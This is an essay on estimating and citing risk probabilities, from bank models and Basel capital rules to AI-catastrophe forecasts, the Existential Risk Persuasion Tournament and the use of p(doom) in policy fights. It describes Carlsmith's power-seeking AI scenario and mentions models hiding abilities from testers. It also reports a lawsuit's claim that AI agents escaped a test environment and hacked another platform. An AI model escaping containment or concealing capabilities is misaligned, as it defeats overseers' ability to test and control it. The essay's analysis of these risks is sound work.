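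In *Recipe for Disaster*, a 2009 Wired article, Felix Salmon blamed Li's formula for the global financial crisis. MacKenzie and Spears think this is mostly wrong. The investment bankers who used the most elaborate versions of the formula lost a lot of money, but not enough to bring down their banks. The ruinous losses came from CDOs made of mortgage-backed securities, on which Citigroup lost $34 billion and Merrill Lynch $26 billion. Rating agencies had rated these CDOs with simpler versions of the formula, and had estimated the chance of default from years in which house prices almost always rose.

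Many investors were allowed to buy only highly rated securities, so the people who built CDOs designed them to earn high ratings. Two of these builders told MacKenzie and Spears that they had used computer programs to find the highest-yielding pools, generally the ones the market thought riskiest, that would still earn top ratings for large tranches. They could download Standard & Poor's software to check. The builders sought out loans whose risk the agencies' models had underestimated, which made the ratings less accurate than they would have been if nobody had relied on them. By contrast, Army engineers did not make a dam more dangerous when they raised its estimated benefits until the benefit-cost ratio passed 1.

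### Why bankers used a model they distrusted

In a companion paper, *'A device for being able to book P&L'*, MacKenzie and Spears ask what investment bankers thought of the Gaussian copula. They draw on 114 interviews, 29 of them with "quants", the people who build financial models. They had interviewed eight quants before the crisis, and five of those gave an opinion of the model. All five criticised it, one calling it "fundamentally flawed", and only the youngest came close to defending it. Five people is a small sample, but hindsight can't explain their criticisms, which they made before the crisis. Better alternatives appeared in the following years, but MacKenzie and Spears found only one bank that had switched.

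The paper's title is one quant's description of what the model was for. P&L, or profit and loss, determined traders' bonuses. Suppose a trader sells a ten-year deal for $100 million and the model values it at $95 million. If the auditors accept that value, the bank can record the $5 million profit immediately and count it towards this year's bonus. If they don't, the bank records $500,000 a year, and the trader will probably have left long before the last of the profit is recorded. The energy company Enron had recorded profits immediately without restraint, and auditors became much stricter after it collapsed in 2001. They accepted values from the Gaussian copula, partly because every other bank used it.

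A bank's risk controllers also used the standard model to decide whether a trader had properly hedged a deal, or offset its risks with other trades. A trader who hedged according to a better model would have seemed to be gambling. Every month, a data company asked banks to price a set of imaginary CDOs and told them how close their prices were to the average. Accountants were happy if their bank's prices were close, and the easiest way to achieve that was to use the same model as everyone else. Agreement between banks was therefore very weak evidence that the prices were right.

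Much of this is legitimising use, since the auditors cared more about whether the model was standard than whether it was accurate. But the bankers also used the model in a way that doesn't fit any of Boswell's categories.

### Numbers that people share

Two CDOs, or two options to buy shares, can differ in so many ways that their prices are hard to compare. Options traders solved this by using the Black-Scholes model, the standard formula for pricing options, to work backwards from an option's price to the share volatility that would justify it. They could then bargain over that one number, so if one trader offered 20 percent and another wanted 24, they might settle on 22. CDO traders did the same with correlation. They could use any model in private, but they needed a common one to talk to each other.

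In *The usefulness of inaccurate models*, Millo and MacKenzie argue more broadly that in the options market between the late 1960s and the early 1990s, methods of managing financial risk succeeded primarily because they helped people communicate and organise their work, and less because the results were accurate. An earlier version was titled *Building a Boundary Object* (2007), and Lahn also applies the term "boundary object" to the range for climate sensitivity.

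An estimate can inform a decision or justify one, but it can also have a third role, *coordination*, in which people use a number because others use it. Traders act on the number, but a different one would often work as well if everyone used it. In 2004 J.P. Morgan tried to get the whole market to quote CDO prices using Vasicek's simple formula. A member of the team recalled that if everyone agreed on it, "it didn't matter whether it was a good model or not".

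The attempt failed. The formula treated every company in a pool as identical, which implied absurd hedges. J.P. Morgan had meant it only for quoting prices, but rivals in America told people that the bank's model was inaccurate, and traders dropped it. This suggests a limit to the argument, since a shared number can be wrong but people still have to find it believable enough to share. Millo and MacKenzie's claim that communication mattered more than accuracy is also hard to establish, because the methods that spread were usually somewhat accurate too.

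### What regulators changed

In 2010 the US Congress told federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules. This took away one reason to design securities to get a particular rating, though many investors still have their own policies about which ratings a security must have for them to buy it.

The Basel Committee's rewritten rules on trading losses require banks that use their own models to base their capital on *expected shortfall*, the average loss on the worst 2.5 percent of days, so the size of a bank's worst losses now affects how much capital it must hold. *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* applies back-tests to individual trading desks as well, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year loses the right to use its model. Banks must also show that the prices they feed into their models come from enough real transactions.

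These changes make it harder to choose a convenient number, but the desk test is slow. Under the same assumptions, a desk that halved its value at risk would take about five months to reach 13 exceptions, and JPMorgan used its faulty model for less than four months.

Another new rule may do more, because it doesn't require anyone to detect a bad model. A bank's total capital requirement can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the regulators' standard formulas would give, however low the bank's own estimates are. If the formulas call for $10 billion of capital, the bank's models can reduce that requirement by at most $2.75 billion. The committee's rules bind a bank only once its country adopts them, and both the European Union and Britain postponed the new rules on trading losses.

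## How much can probabilities of AI catastrophe tell a decision-maker?

Nobody can check an estimated probability of human extinction against repeated outcomes, whereas a bank finds out within months if it has been underestimating its trading losses. The extinction estimate's value to a decision-maker therefore depends heavily on how people arrived at it.

### Four ways to get a number

The cheapest way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to survey AI researchers. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to something as bad as extinction. Researchers who already worry about this may be more likely to reply, which would push the figure up. In a *forecasting tournament*, participants have months to think and argue with opponents, and they can win prizes for doing well. In *expert elicitation*,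 specialists guess separately, discuss their guesses and then guess again. Analysts can also split a risk into steps, estimate the probability of each and multiply them, much as Rasmussen's team did for nuclear reactors.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used steps to estimate the risk by 2070 from AI systems that seek power. Rose Hadshar, in a post written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists the first four:

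- a 65 percent chance that people become able to build AI that plans and acts strategically, at a price they can afford
- an 80 percent chance that they have strong incentives to build and use it
- a 40 percent chance that versions which don't seek power are much harder to build than attractive versions which do
- a 65 percent chance that some systems in use then seek power on a scale that causes, say, $1 trillion of damage

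Each figure assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Multiplied together, they give about 14 percent, and Carlsmith's estimate for a full existential catastrophe was 5 percent. Few people could explain why they believe 65 percent rather than 78, which is a fifth higher. Yet if all four figures were a fifth higher, their product would be 28 percent, and if all were a fifth lower, it would be 6 percent.

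Multiplying probabilities also goes wrong when people treat linked steps as independent. The blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had assumed a 50 percent chance of surviving each of six stages. But a candidate who survives three stages is probably popular, and so has a better than even chance of surviving the fourth. Engineers who assumed that reactor pumps fail independently made the same mistake.

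### A ransomware attack in six stages

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate step-by-step method, developed at the nonprofit SaferAI and tested mainly on cyberattacks. A companion paper, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), explains why it is needed. AI companies mostly measure what their models can do, but a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate. A model that writes excellent malware adds little risk if few criminals use it or if their victims' defences stop them at a later step.

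The analysts first choose a few scenarios that seem representative, because combining types of attacker, target and method gave 560 possibilities for cyberattacks alone. They then split each scenario into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. They also break the chance of success into steps. To hold a small company's data to ransom, for example, criminals have to run their code on its computers, gain administrator privileges and collect confidential files.

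In the third stage, the analysts estimated the risk without AI. Their best guesses for those three steps were 50 percent (range 20 to 90), 70 percent (range 25 to 90) and 90 percent (range 75 to 95). Multiplying the best guesses gives a combined chance of about 32 percent. Using the low end of every range gives 4 percent, and using the high end gives 77 percent. The analysts noted beside each estimate that the sources for it were weak.

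Next they choose a relevant benchmark, a standard set of tasks for testing AI, for each step. One of these benchmarks, Cybench, consists of hacking puzzles. In the fifth stage they ask experts to suppose that a particular puzzle is the hardest an AI model can reliably solve, and to estimate how likely criminals with that model would be to complete the step. Each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the range contains the true value. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again.

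They do this for about five levels of difficulty per step, and one scenario can take them up to a month of part-time work. To save time, the team had a language model play five imaginary cybersecurity experts and averaged their answers. The results closely followed those of one of the two groups of human experts.

In the last stage, a computer picks a value for each quantity from one expert's ranges, calculates the total damage, and repeats this many times. Analysts can use the resulting spread of outcomes to estimate, say, the chance that annual damage exceeds $1 billion. Because the computer picks each value separately, all three steps in the ransom example would fall at the bottom of their ranges only about once in 8,000 tries. Picking values separately makes the spread too narrow if the estimates share a flaw, such as reliance on the same weak sources.

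To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of twelve probabilities and sent them to a cybersecurity expert. The expert disagreed with all three, which they took as a sign that the process works. But they had warned the expert that some values might be false, and two of the three objections were mild. When they raised the chance of gaining an administrator's powers from 70 to 90 percent, the expert said only that the estimates felt "a little high".

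Outside evidence may provide a better test. One of their models predicts a large rise in a certain kind of ransomware attack once AI can solve nearly all of another benchmark. Security companies should be able to see a rise that large, and if they don't, something in the model is probably wrong. This test is much closer to a bank's back-test than anything available for p(doom).

But the method does not estimate the total risk from AI, and its inventors say it probably understates the risk of rare, very large losses. They also assume that companies' tests reveal what a model can do. The calculation leaves out the chance that testers missed an ability or that the model hid one, which the inventors expect would matter more than any other number if they included it.

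### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The best-known attempt to put a probability on extinction itself is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to Williams, its 169 participants were 80 experts on various dangers and 89 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for persuading others. Because the answers could not be scored until 2100, the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast.

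Extinction meant that AI had left fewer than 5,000 people alive. A catastrophe meant that it had killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. These were the median answers from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
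| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Individual estimates vary much more than the medians do. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. According to titotal, AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction within a few years ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the published account of the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of argument. They suspect that people looked for evidence that confirmed their opinions because no result would soon prove them wrong. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future.

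There may also be more mundane reasons. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* complained of slow written exchanges and anonymous teammates, and another commenter pointed out that 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts were also an unusual group, since about 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger.

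In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people sceptical about AI risk and 11 worried about it to find out why they disagreed. Much of the disagreement came from differences in worldview that went well beyond AI.

By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's short-term questions. Its report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that superforecasters underestimated it more. Experts who gave higher estimates of long-term risk were not meaningfully more or less accurate on these questions, so the scores don't settle whether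 0.38 percent or 3 percent is the better estimate.

The superforecasters' figure may be out of date, because participants stopped updating their forecasts a month before ChatGPT came out. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, is built by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 percent. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because fewer people answered.) Faster progress would therefore raise both estimates but leave most of the relative gap between them. The experts' figure was about nine times the superforecasters' without this assumption and six times with it.

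The form of the question can affect the estimate even more than who answers it. When the institute asked college graduates for a percentage, their median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent. It then gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute guessed that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, but the tournament had not tested them in this way.

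### No reference class, no theory, no track record

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities. They write that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by pointing to similar past events, a theory or a record of good forecasts, but that none of these is available for AI extinction.

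An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of similar drivers, who form a *reference class*. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for AI, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class, so the difference between estimating risk for drivers and for AI is one of degree. Price also describes a difference of degree when discussing the shuttle estimates.

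A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has caused a global catastrophe in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming. The risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how governments respond to them, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

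*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) argues that analysts cannot even list the AI disasters that need probabilities, whereas a regulator testing a new drug already knows what liver damage looks like. The paper proposes that one group write detailed stories of AI disasters and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the odds and cost of each. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta. Detailed scenarios give experts something definite to judge, but the method can only cover disasters that somebody has imagined.

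That leaves the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting extinction. They also use a thought experiment to argue that the usual scores barely penalize people who exaggerate small risks.

### How long could an exaggerator go unnoticed?

Two hypothetical forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does the same but never goes below 1 percent, even for a one-in-a-million event. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F is clearly better, but showing this takes a huge number of forecasts.

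Suppose the judges use the *logarithmic score*, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. F and G differ only on the 1 percent of events whose true probability is below 0.01. F's expected score on those events is better by about 0.01/4, or 0.0025. The average gap over all events is a hundredth of that, or 0.000025.

Luck has a far bigger effect. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of the scores at about 0.1, so luck typically moves the average of N scores by √(0.1/N). This movement shrinks to the size of the gap, 0.000025, only when N reaches 0.1/0.000025², or 160 million forecasts.

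The *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), is even less sensitive. With it, the gap is about 0.01³/3, or 0.00000033, and N is about 900 billion. This agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that exposing G with 95 percent confidence would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the first score and a trillion with the Brier score.

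These numbers assume that F and G forecast different events. If they answered the same questions, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough with the logarithmic score. If the judges asked only about events with true probabilities below 1 percent, roughly 1,000 would be enough. G would expect ten of those events to happen, but only about five would. So a patient organisation could identify people who exaggerate small risks in general. It still couldn't tell whether someone who is good at judging rare storms and bankruptcies is also good at judging AI. On that question, the argument from reference classes seems much stronger than the argument from scoring.

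Narayanan and Kapoor also think that the logarithmic score encourages high estimates, because a forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it happens. A forecaster who finds 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 equally plausible does best by reporting the average, about 5 percent. But this is not obviously a bias, because a government also needs the average to calculate the expected harm.

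Narayanan and Kapoor's concern about who makes the forecasts is harder to dismiss. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to spend months forecasting it. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think those who want to restrict AI bear the burden of proof. But that is a view about what governments owe their citizens, and it isn't evidence about whether the estimates are too high.

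### What happens without a number

An argument that gives no probability still relies on a guess about the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", but a reader can't tell whether negligible means 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a billion. Vague words are also harder to prove wrong. Murray and colleagues point out that if analysts predict a tenfold rise in damage and nothing happens, they are clearly wrong, but almost no result could clearly disprove a prediction that damage will rise "significantly".

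Governments have to decide on safety rules even when they have no reliable probability of catastrophe. Suppose a rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe by a tenth. On a simple cost-benefit test, it is worth adopting if the risk is above 0.1 percent (0.1 percent × one-tenth × $100 trillion = $10 billion). An official who rejects the rule for lack of a reliable probability has acted as if the risk were below that level. A popular defence of extinction estimates, quoted by titotal, is that it can be better to make up a number and base a decision on it than to make up the decision. titotal doubts that such estimates are informative and replies that a made-up number will probably be a bad one.

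A rough probability can still be enough to make a decision. If the tournament's median extinction estimates applied to this catastrophe, both 0.38 and 3 percent would justify the $10 billion rule. If the rule cost $100 billion, the risk would have to be above 1 percent to justify it, and the two groups would disagree about adopting it. Similarly, when the organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different disasters, superforecasters and experts both gave AI the largest share, although their estimates of extinction by 2100 differed by a factor of eight. Such a choice also depends on how much others already spend and how much good more money would do.

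Uncertainty about the risk isn't a reason for inaction either. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. A reader objected in a comment that if the risk is so hard to estimate, they can't be confident in those claims. The reader also thought that good policies should help whether the risk is high or negligible.

Uncertainty does not justify choosing a moderate-sounding figure. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and, to avoid sounding overconfident, puts the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone in the next 50 years at 5 percent. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his answer is about 700 times too high.

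Another reader pointed out that a government judging a policy needs to know how much the policy would change the risk, and even a well-forecast p(doom) doesn't measure that. A forecaster may say 1 percent because they expect strict regulation. If ministers then decided not to regulate because the figure was low, they would remove the reason it was low. Forecasters could avoid this by estimating the risk both with and without the policy, but it is hard to say what "without" means for AI, because companies make their products more controllable anyway in order to sell them.

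### Per conversation or per year

People who agree on all the facts can still report very different probabilities. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) examines this problem in the European Union's main law on AI. The law defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and puts stricter duties on higher-risk systems. It does not define the event whose probability matters, and the European Commission has not published a method for calculating it.

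Suppose a chatbot has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing serious harm in any one conversation. If people have 10 million conversations with it in a year, the chance of at least one serious harm is 63 percent. With 100 million conversations, at least one is almost certain. The company can truthfully report either the tiny probability per conversation or the large one per year.

Aviation regulators avoid this ambiguity by stating the unit. Murray and colleagues cite the American rule that a failure that would prevent a safe landing must happen less than once per billion flight hours. For one aircraft in constant flight, that is once in 114,155 years. A fleet of 20,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could meet the same standard and still have one such failure about every 17 years.

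Analysts also have to decide what to conclude when they haven't observed any harm. Suppose a company reviews 1,000 conversations and finds no serious harm. It could report a probability of zero, the rate it observed. A statistician who began by treating every possible rate as equally likely would estimate 0.1 percent. A cautious regulator might use the highest rate that the data don't clearly rule out, about 0.3 percent. Over 10 million conversations, these estimates imply zero, about 10,000 and about 30,000 serious harms, respectively.

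Gasiola and colleagues warn that companies could exploit such choices, a practice they call "risk hacking". A company that counts unobserved harms as impossible has a reason to review as few conversations as it can. Companies could act on this incentive because the law lets them assess some of their own systems. For example, a company whose product falls in a listed high-risk area can avoid the stricter duties if it concludes that the product poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, which would at least show regulators how much the estimates depend on the interpretation.

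Anyone who quotes the tournament can likewise choose among very different figures. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 1 in a million, and the chance of a catastrophe from AI by 2100 at about 1 in 50. The second figure is some 20,000 times the first, though the same people gave both in the same month. The AI experts' forecasts, and forecasts that assume general intelligence arrives by 2070, provide more figures to choose from. A minister who has already decided for or against new rules can therefore quote the higher or lower figure to support that decision without misrepresenting the evidence.

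## How are AI risk estimates used in public argument?

People cite the danger of AI both as a reason to stop developing it and as a reason to develop it faster, so an estimate of the danger isn't enough by itself to decide between these policies. The estimate may still be someone's real reason for supporting a policy. One clue is whether they formed their view of the risk before or after they began supporting it.

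### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate the largest AI models. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. It would have required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill set no maximum acceptable probability of harm, and much of the public debate was about how dangerous AI was in general.

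The three computer scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks took positions on the bill that matched their estimates of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 percent, and Yoshua Bengio, who is also very worried, supported it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. He has put the chance below 0.01 percent, lower than the chance of extinction from an asteroid.

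Hinton's estimate seems to have come before his advocacy. He had thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, changed his mind in early 2023, and then left Google to warn about the danger. LeCun had also dismissed the danger for years before anyone drafted the bill. But his employer, Meta, gave its models away and would have faced new duties, so his opinion matched its interests. An outsider can't tell how much each influenced his position on the bill.

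Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that the state shouldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so model size was probably not the main obstacle. Companies had fought SB 1047 over legal liability, whereas the much lighter SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. An expert group that Newsom convened after the veto had recommended more transparency, and he may have been persuaded. Either way, the burden on companies explains the two decisions better than any change in the estimated risk.

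### The lawsuit against five AI companies

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups suing under California's unfair competition law asked a San Francisco court to halt development of the most advanced models at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the practices the groups call unlawful include developing artificial general intelligence at all. No court had ruled on the claims when the article appeared on 13 November.

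Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the defendants' own warnings and endorses them, saying "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." It says the companies give "terrifying and intolerably high odds" of extreme devastation, including the death of everyone on Earth. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who in 2025 put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. That phrase covers much more than extinction, so the figure doesn't show that Amodei sees a 25 percent chance of everyone dying. The complaint also quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman, who said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world".

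The plaintiffs' use of Amodei's figure is substantiating in Boswell's sense, since the size of the figure probably didn't determine their position. If he had said 10 percent, they could have filed almost the same complaint, because most people would find a 10 percent chance of disaster intolerable too. They also describe harm that has already happened, such as AI agents that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in July 2026 and hacked another company's platform.

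In a court case, the estimate can be useful even if it is inaccurate. The plaintiffs want to show that the companies knew their products were dangerous and built them anyway, and a chief executive's estimate of 25 percent is good evidence of that even if the true probability is far lower. However, a company that expects its leaders' estimates to turn up in lawsuits has a reason to stop giving them.

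### Arguments against restrictions

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made one of the best-known cases against regulation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He dismisses the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity as a category error, arguing that a machine is not alive and has no goals. He divides the people who warn about this danger into "Baptists", who believe what they say, and "bootleggers", who would profit from rules that keep out competitors. Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and opposed SB 1047. A reader might discount his reassurances by the same reasoning, but we can't infer the size of the risk from either side's motives.

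Andreessen's argument rules out even a small risk. By the laws of probability, someone who starts with an estimate of exactly zero must keep it whatever evidence they see, so the estimate can't help anyone decide when to change course.

On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump also dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity as a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). By 19 November he was telling foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but he also said in the same remarks that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). He still opposed strict rules after his description of the danger had changed, which suggests that his opposition never depended on the danger being a hoax.

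### Danger as a reason to build

Some people who think AI is very dangerous have concluded that they should build it themselves. In February 2015, Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. That May, in an email later made public in a lawsuit, he told Elon Musk that stopping AI was almost certainly impossible and that it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI that December. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* traces the company's founding to the same "doomer" writings that now alarm its opponents.

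Going by these dates, Altman believed in the danger before the company existed. But the decision to build also depended on believing that somebody would build the technology anyway and that OpenAI would be more careful. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 30 percent if a careless company leads and 20 percent if a careful one does. If a careful company joins the race and has a one in three chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 30 percent to about 27 percent. But if its arrival also makes everyone hurry, adding 5 points to the risk whoever leads, the overall risk rises to about 32 percent (one-third of 25 plus two-thirds of 35). A founder who knows only that p(doom) is about 30 percent can't tell whether joining would lower the risk or raise it.

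The plaintiffs in San Francisco quote Amodei's 25 percent estimate as a reason to stop, while Amodei continues to run an AI company. They draw different conclusions because they disagree much less about the figure than about whether others would stop too and what a careful company achieves by competing.

The argument also suits anyone who wanted to build AI for other reasons, since they can use every new warning to make the case for their own company. The journalist Karen Hao makes this criticism in her New York Times essay *Silicon Valley Is at an Inflection Point* (2025). She writes that companies claim "they alone have the scientific and moral clarity" to control a technology that would be hellish if China developed it first.

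### Who may set thresholds for military AI?

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that this kind of reasoning is lowering safety standards for military AI. No society has agreed how much risk from AI it will tolerate. In their view, AI companies and AI safety organisations have filled this gap with their own ranking, in which losing an arms race or losing control of a superintelligence is worse than fielding an unreliable system. People can accept this argument without estimating any probabilities, as long as they agree on which danger is greater.

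They also accuse these groups of "safety revisionism", which means giving established engineering terms weaker meanings. For example, engineers use the term *safety case* for a structured argument that a specific system meets a preset threshold in a specific setting. Under one industrial standard, a safety device in the strictest grade may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. AI companies apply the same term to general-purpose models and to claims such as not causing "large-scale catastrophe", without defining that phrase or setting a numerical threshold. Khlaaf and West fear that military officials will recognize the term and assume that the usual engineering checks have been done.

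They cite Chauncey Starr, the engineer whose style of comparing risks inspired the summary of WASH-1400, for the principle that technologists shouldn't set thresholds. Starr held that in a democracy a technologist's job ends with measuring the risk, and that letting experts also decide what is acceptable is a mark of an autocratic society. He also distinguished between valuing harm on an individual scale and on a societal scale. Disabling one person for a year is worse on the individual scale than disabling 365 people for a day each, but the two count equally on the societal scale, where only the total matters. Starr thought that armies and autocracies relied too much on the societal scale, while democracies used both.

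Starr didn't keep to this division of labour himself. Khlaaf and West note that he recommended limits for nuclear power, with an upper bound of 1 death per 10,000 people a year and a design target of 1 in 100 million. In a country of 300 million people, those limits equal 30,000 and 3 deaths a year. The history of nuclear power also doesn't fit Khlaaf and West's claim that broad democratic deliberation largely set American safety thresholds. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff came up with its accident goal themselves, and the commission withheld its updated worst-case death toll.

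There is better evidence for the influence of an arms race than for the influence of existential risk. Khlaaf and West cite newspaper and magazine articles, among other sources, for both. In one, Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a former White House official, argued for keeping advanced chips from China, which is different from waiving tests on American weapons. Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt wrote another, and in a longer paper published the same month they warned against a crash programme to build superintelligence because rivals might respond with sabotage. Khlaaf and West also quote Vice-President JD Vance, who said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, but he was dismissing worries about AI rather than invoking them. Khlaaf and West reply that loose talk of speculative dangers made safety easy to dismiss. If both raising the alarm and mocking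 it count as support, however, their claim becomes very hard to test.

Khlaaf and West don't provide a case in which officials cited existential risk when they relaxed a particular requirement, which would be the strongest test. They do show that a Pentagon task force evaluated language models by their general capabilities and that a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation" succeeded it, although the US Navy's chief information officer had advised against using commercial models in operations. But the Pentagon already wanted AI in 2017, when its Project Maven began using it to analyse drone video and few people in Washington had heard of existential risk from AI. If officials now cite such risks, they are more likely to be defending an existing policy than acting on a new fear.

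The complaint about terminology also has a good answer in *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025), which defends the simple view that AI safety covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems. On this view, people who reserve the term for future catastrophes define it too narrowly, and so do people who treat it as a branch of safety engineering. Testing a targeting system for errors and studying whether a model might deceive its developers would both count. This doesn't answer Khlaaf and West's best point, which is that companies are deciding how much risk other people should bear and rarely state the amount. That point doesn't depend on anyone's motives.

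### p(doom) as a badge

Listeners can also learn something about a person from their p(doom). "What's your p(doom)?" has become a conversation starter at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about the danger from AI, asks his guests the question with a jingle.

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, studied how the AI safety community sustains itself. They argue that its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize contests both produce knowledge and build the community. They see this as a reason to examine the community's claims closely as they gain influence over policy.

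Giving a p(doom) fits this description well. Someone who answers "20 percent" shows that they take the danger seriously and accept subjective probability as a way to discuss it. The number may matter less than the willingness to give one. In the online discussion *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin?*, one person defended forecasting partly because it can show people that AI safety work is important, though they granted that it could also show the opposite. But all research communities have habits that bind their members together, and a forecast can signal membership and still be good. Ahmed and colleagues describe what the practices do for the community, and that doesn't establish whether the estimates are right.

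In 2023 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, gave an interviewer a p(doom) of 15 percent and presented it as optimistic. A 15 percent chance of killing everyone alive amounts to 1.2 billion expected deaths, so it sounds optimistic only next to the higher estimates in circulation. Khan's agency was dealing with AI mainly as a matter of fraud, privacy and competition, and it is hard to think of anything it would have done differently if she had said 5 or 30 percent.

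Some people do revise their figures for a reason. The economist Noah Smith told Shapira that the chance of extinction was 0.1 percent. He raised the figure when he returned to the podcast a few months later, because he had come to think that a "genie" was more dangerous than a "god". This suggests that his estimate wasn't only a sign of group membership, though no decision of his seems to have depended on the change.

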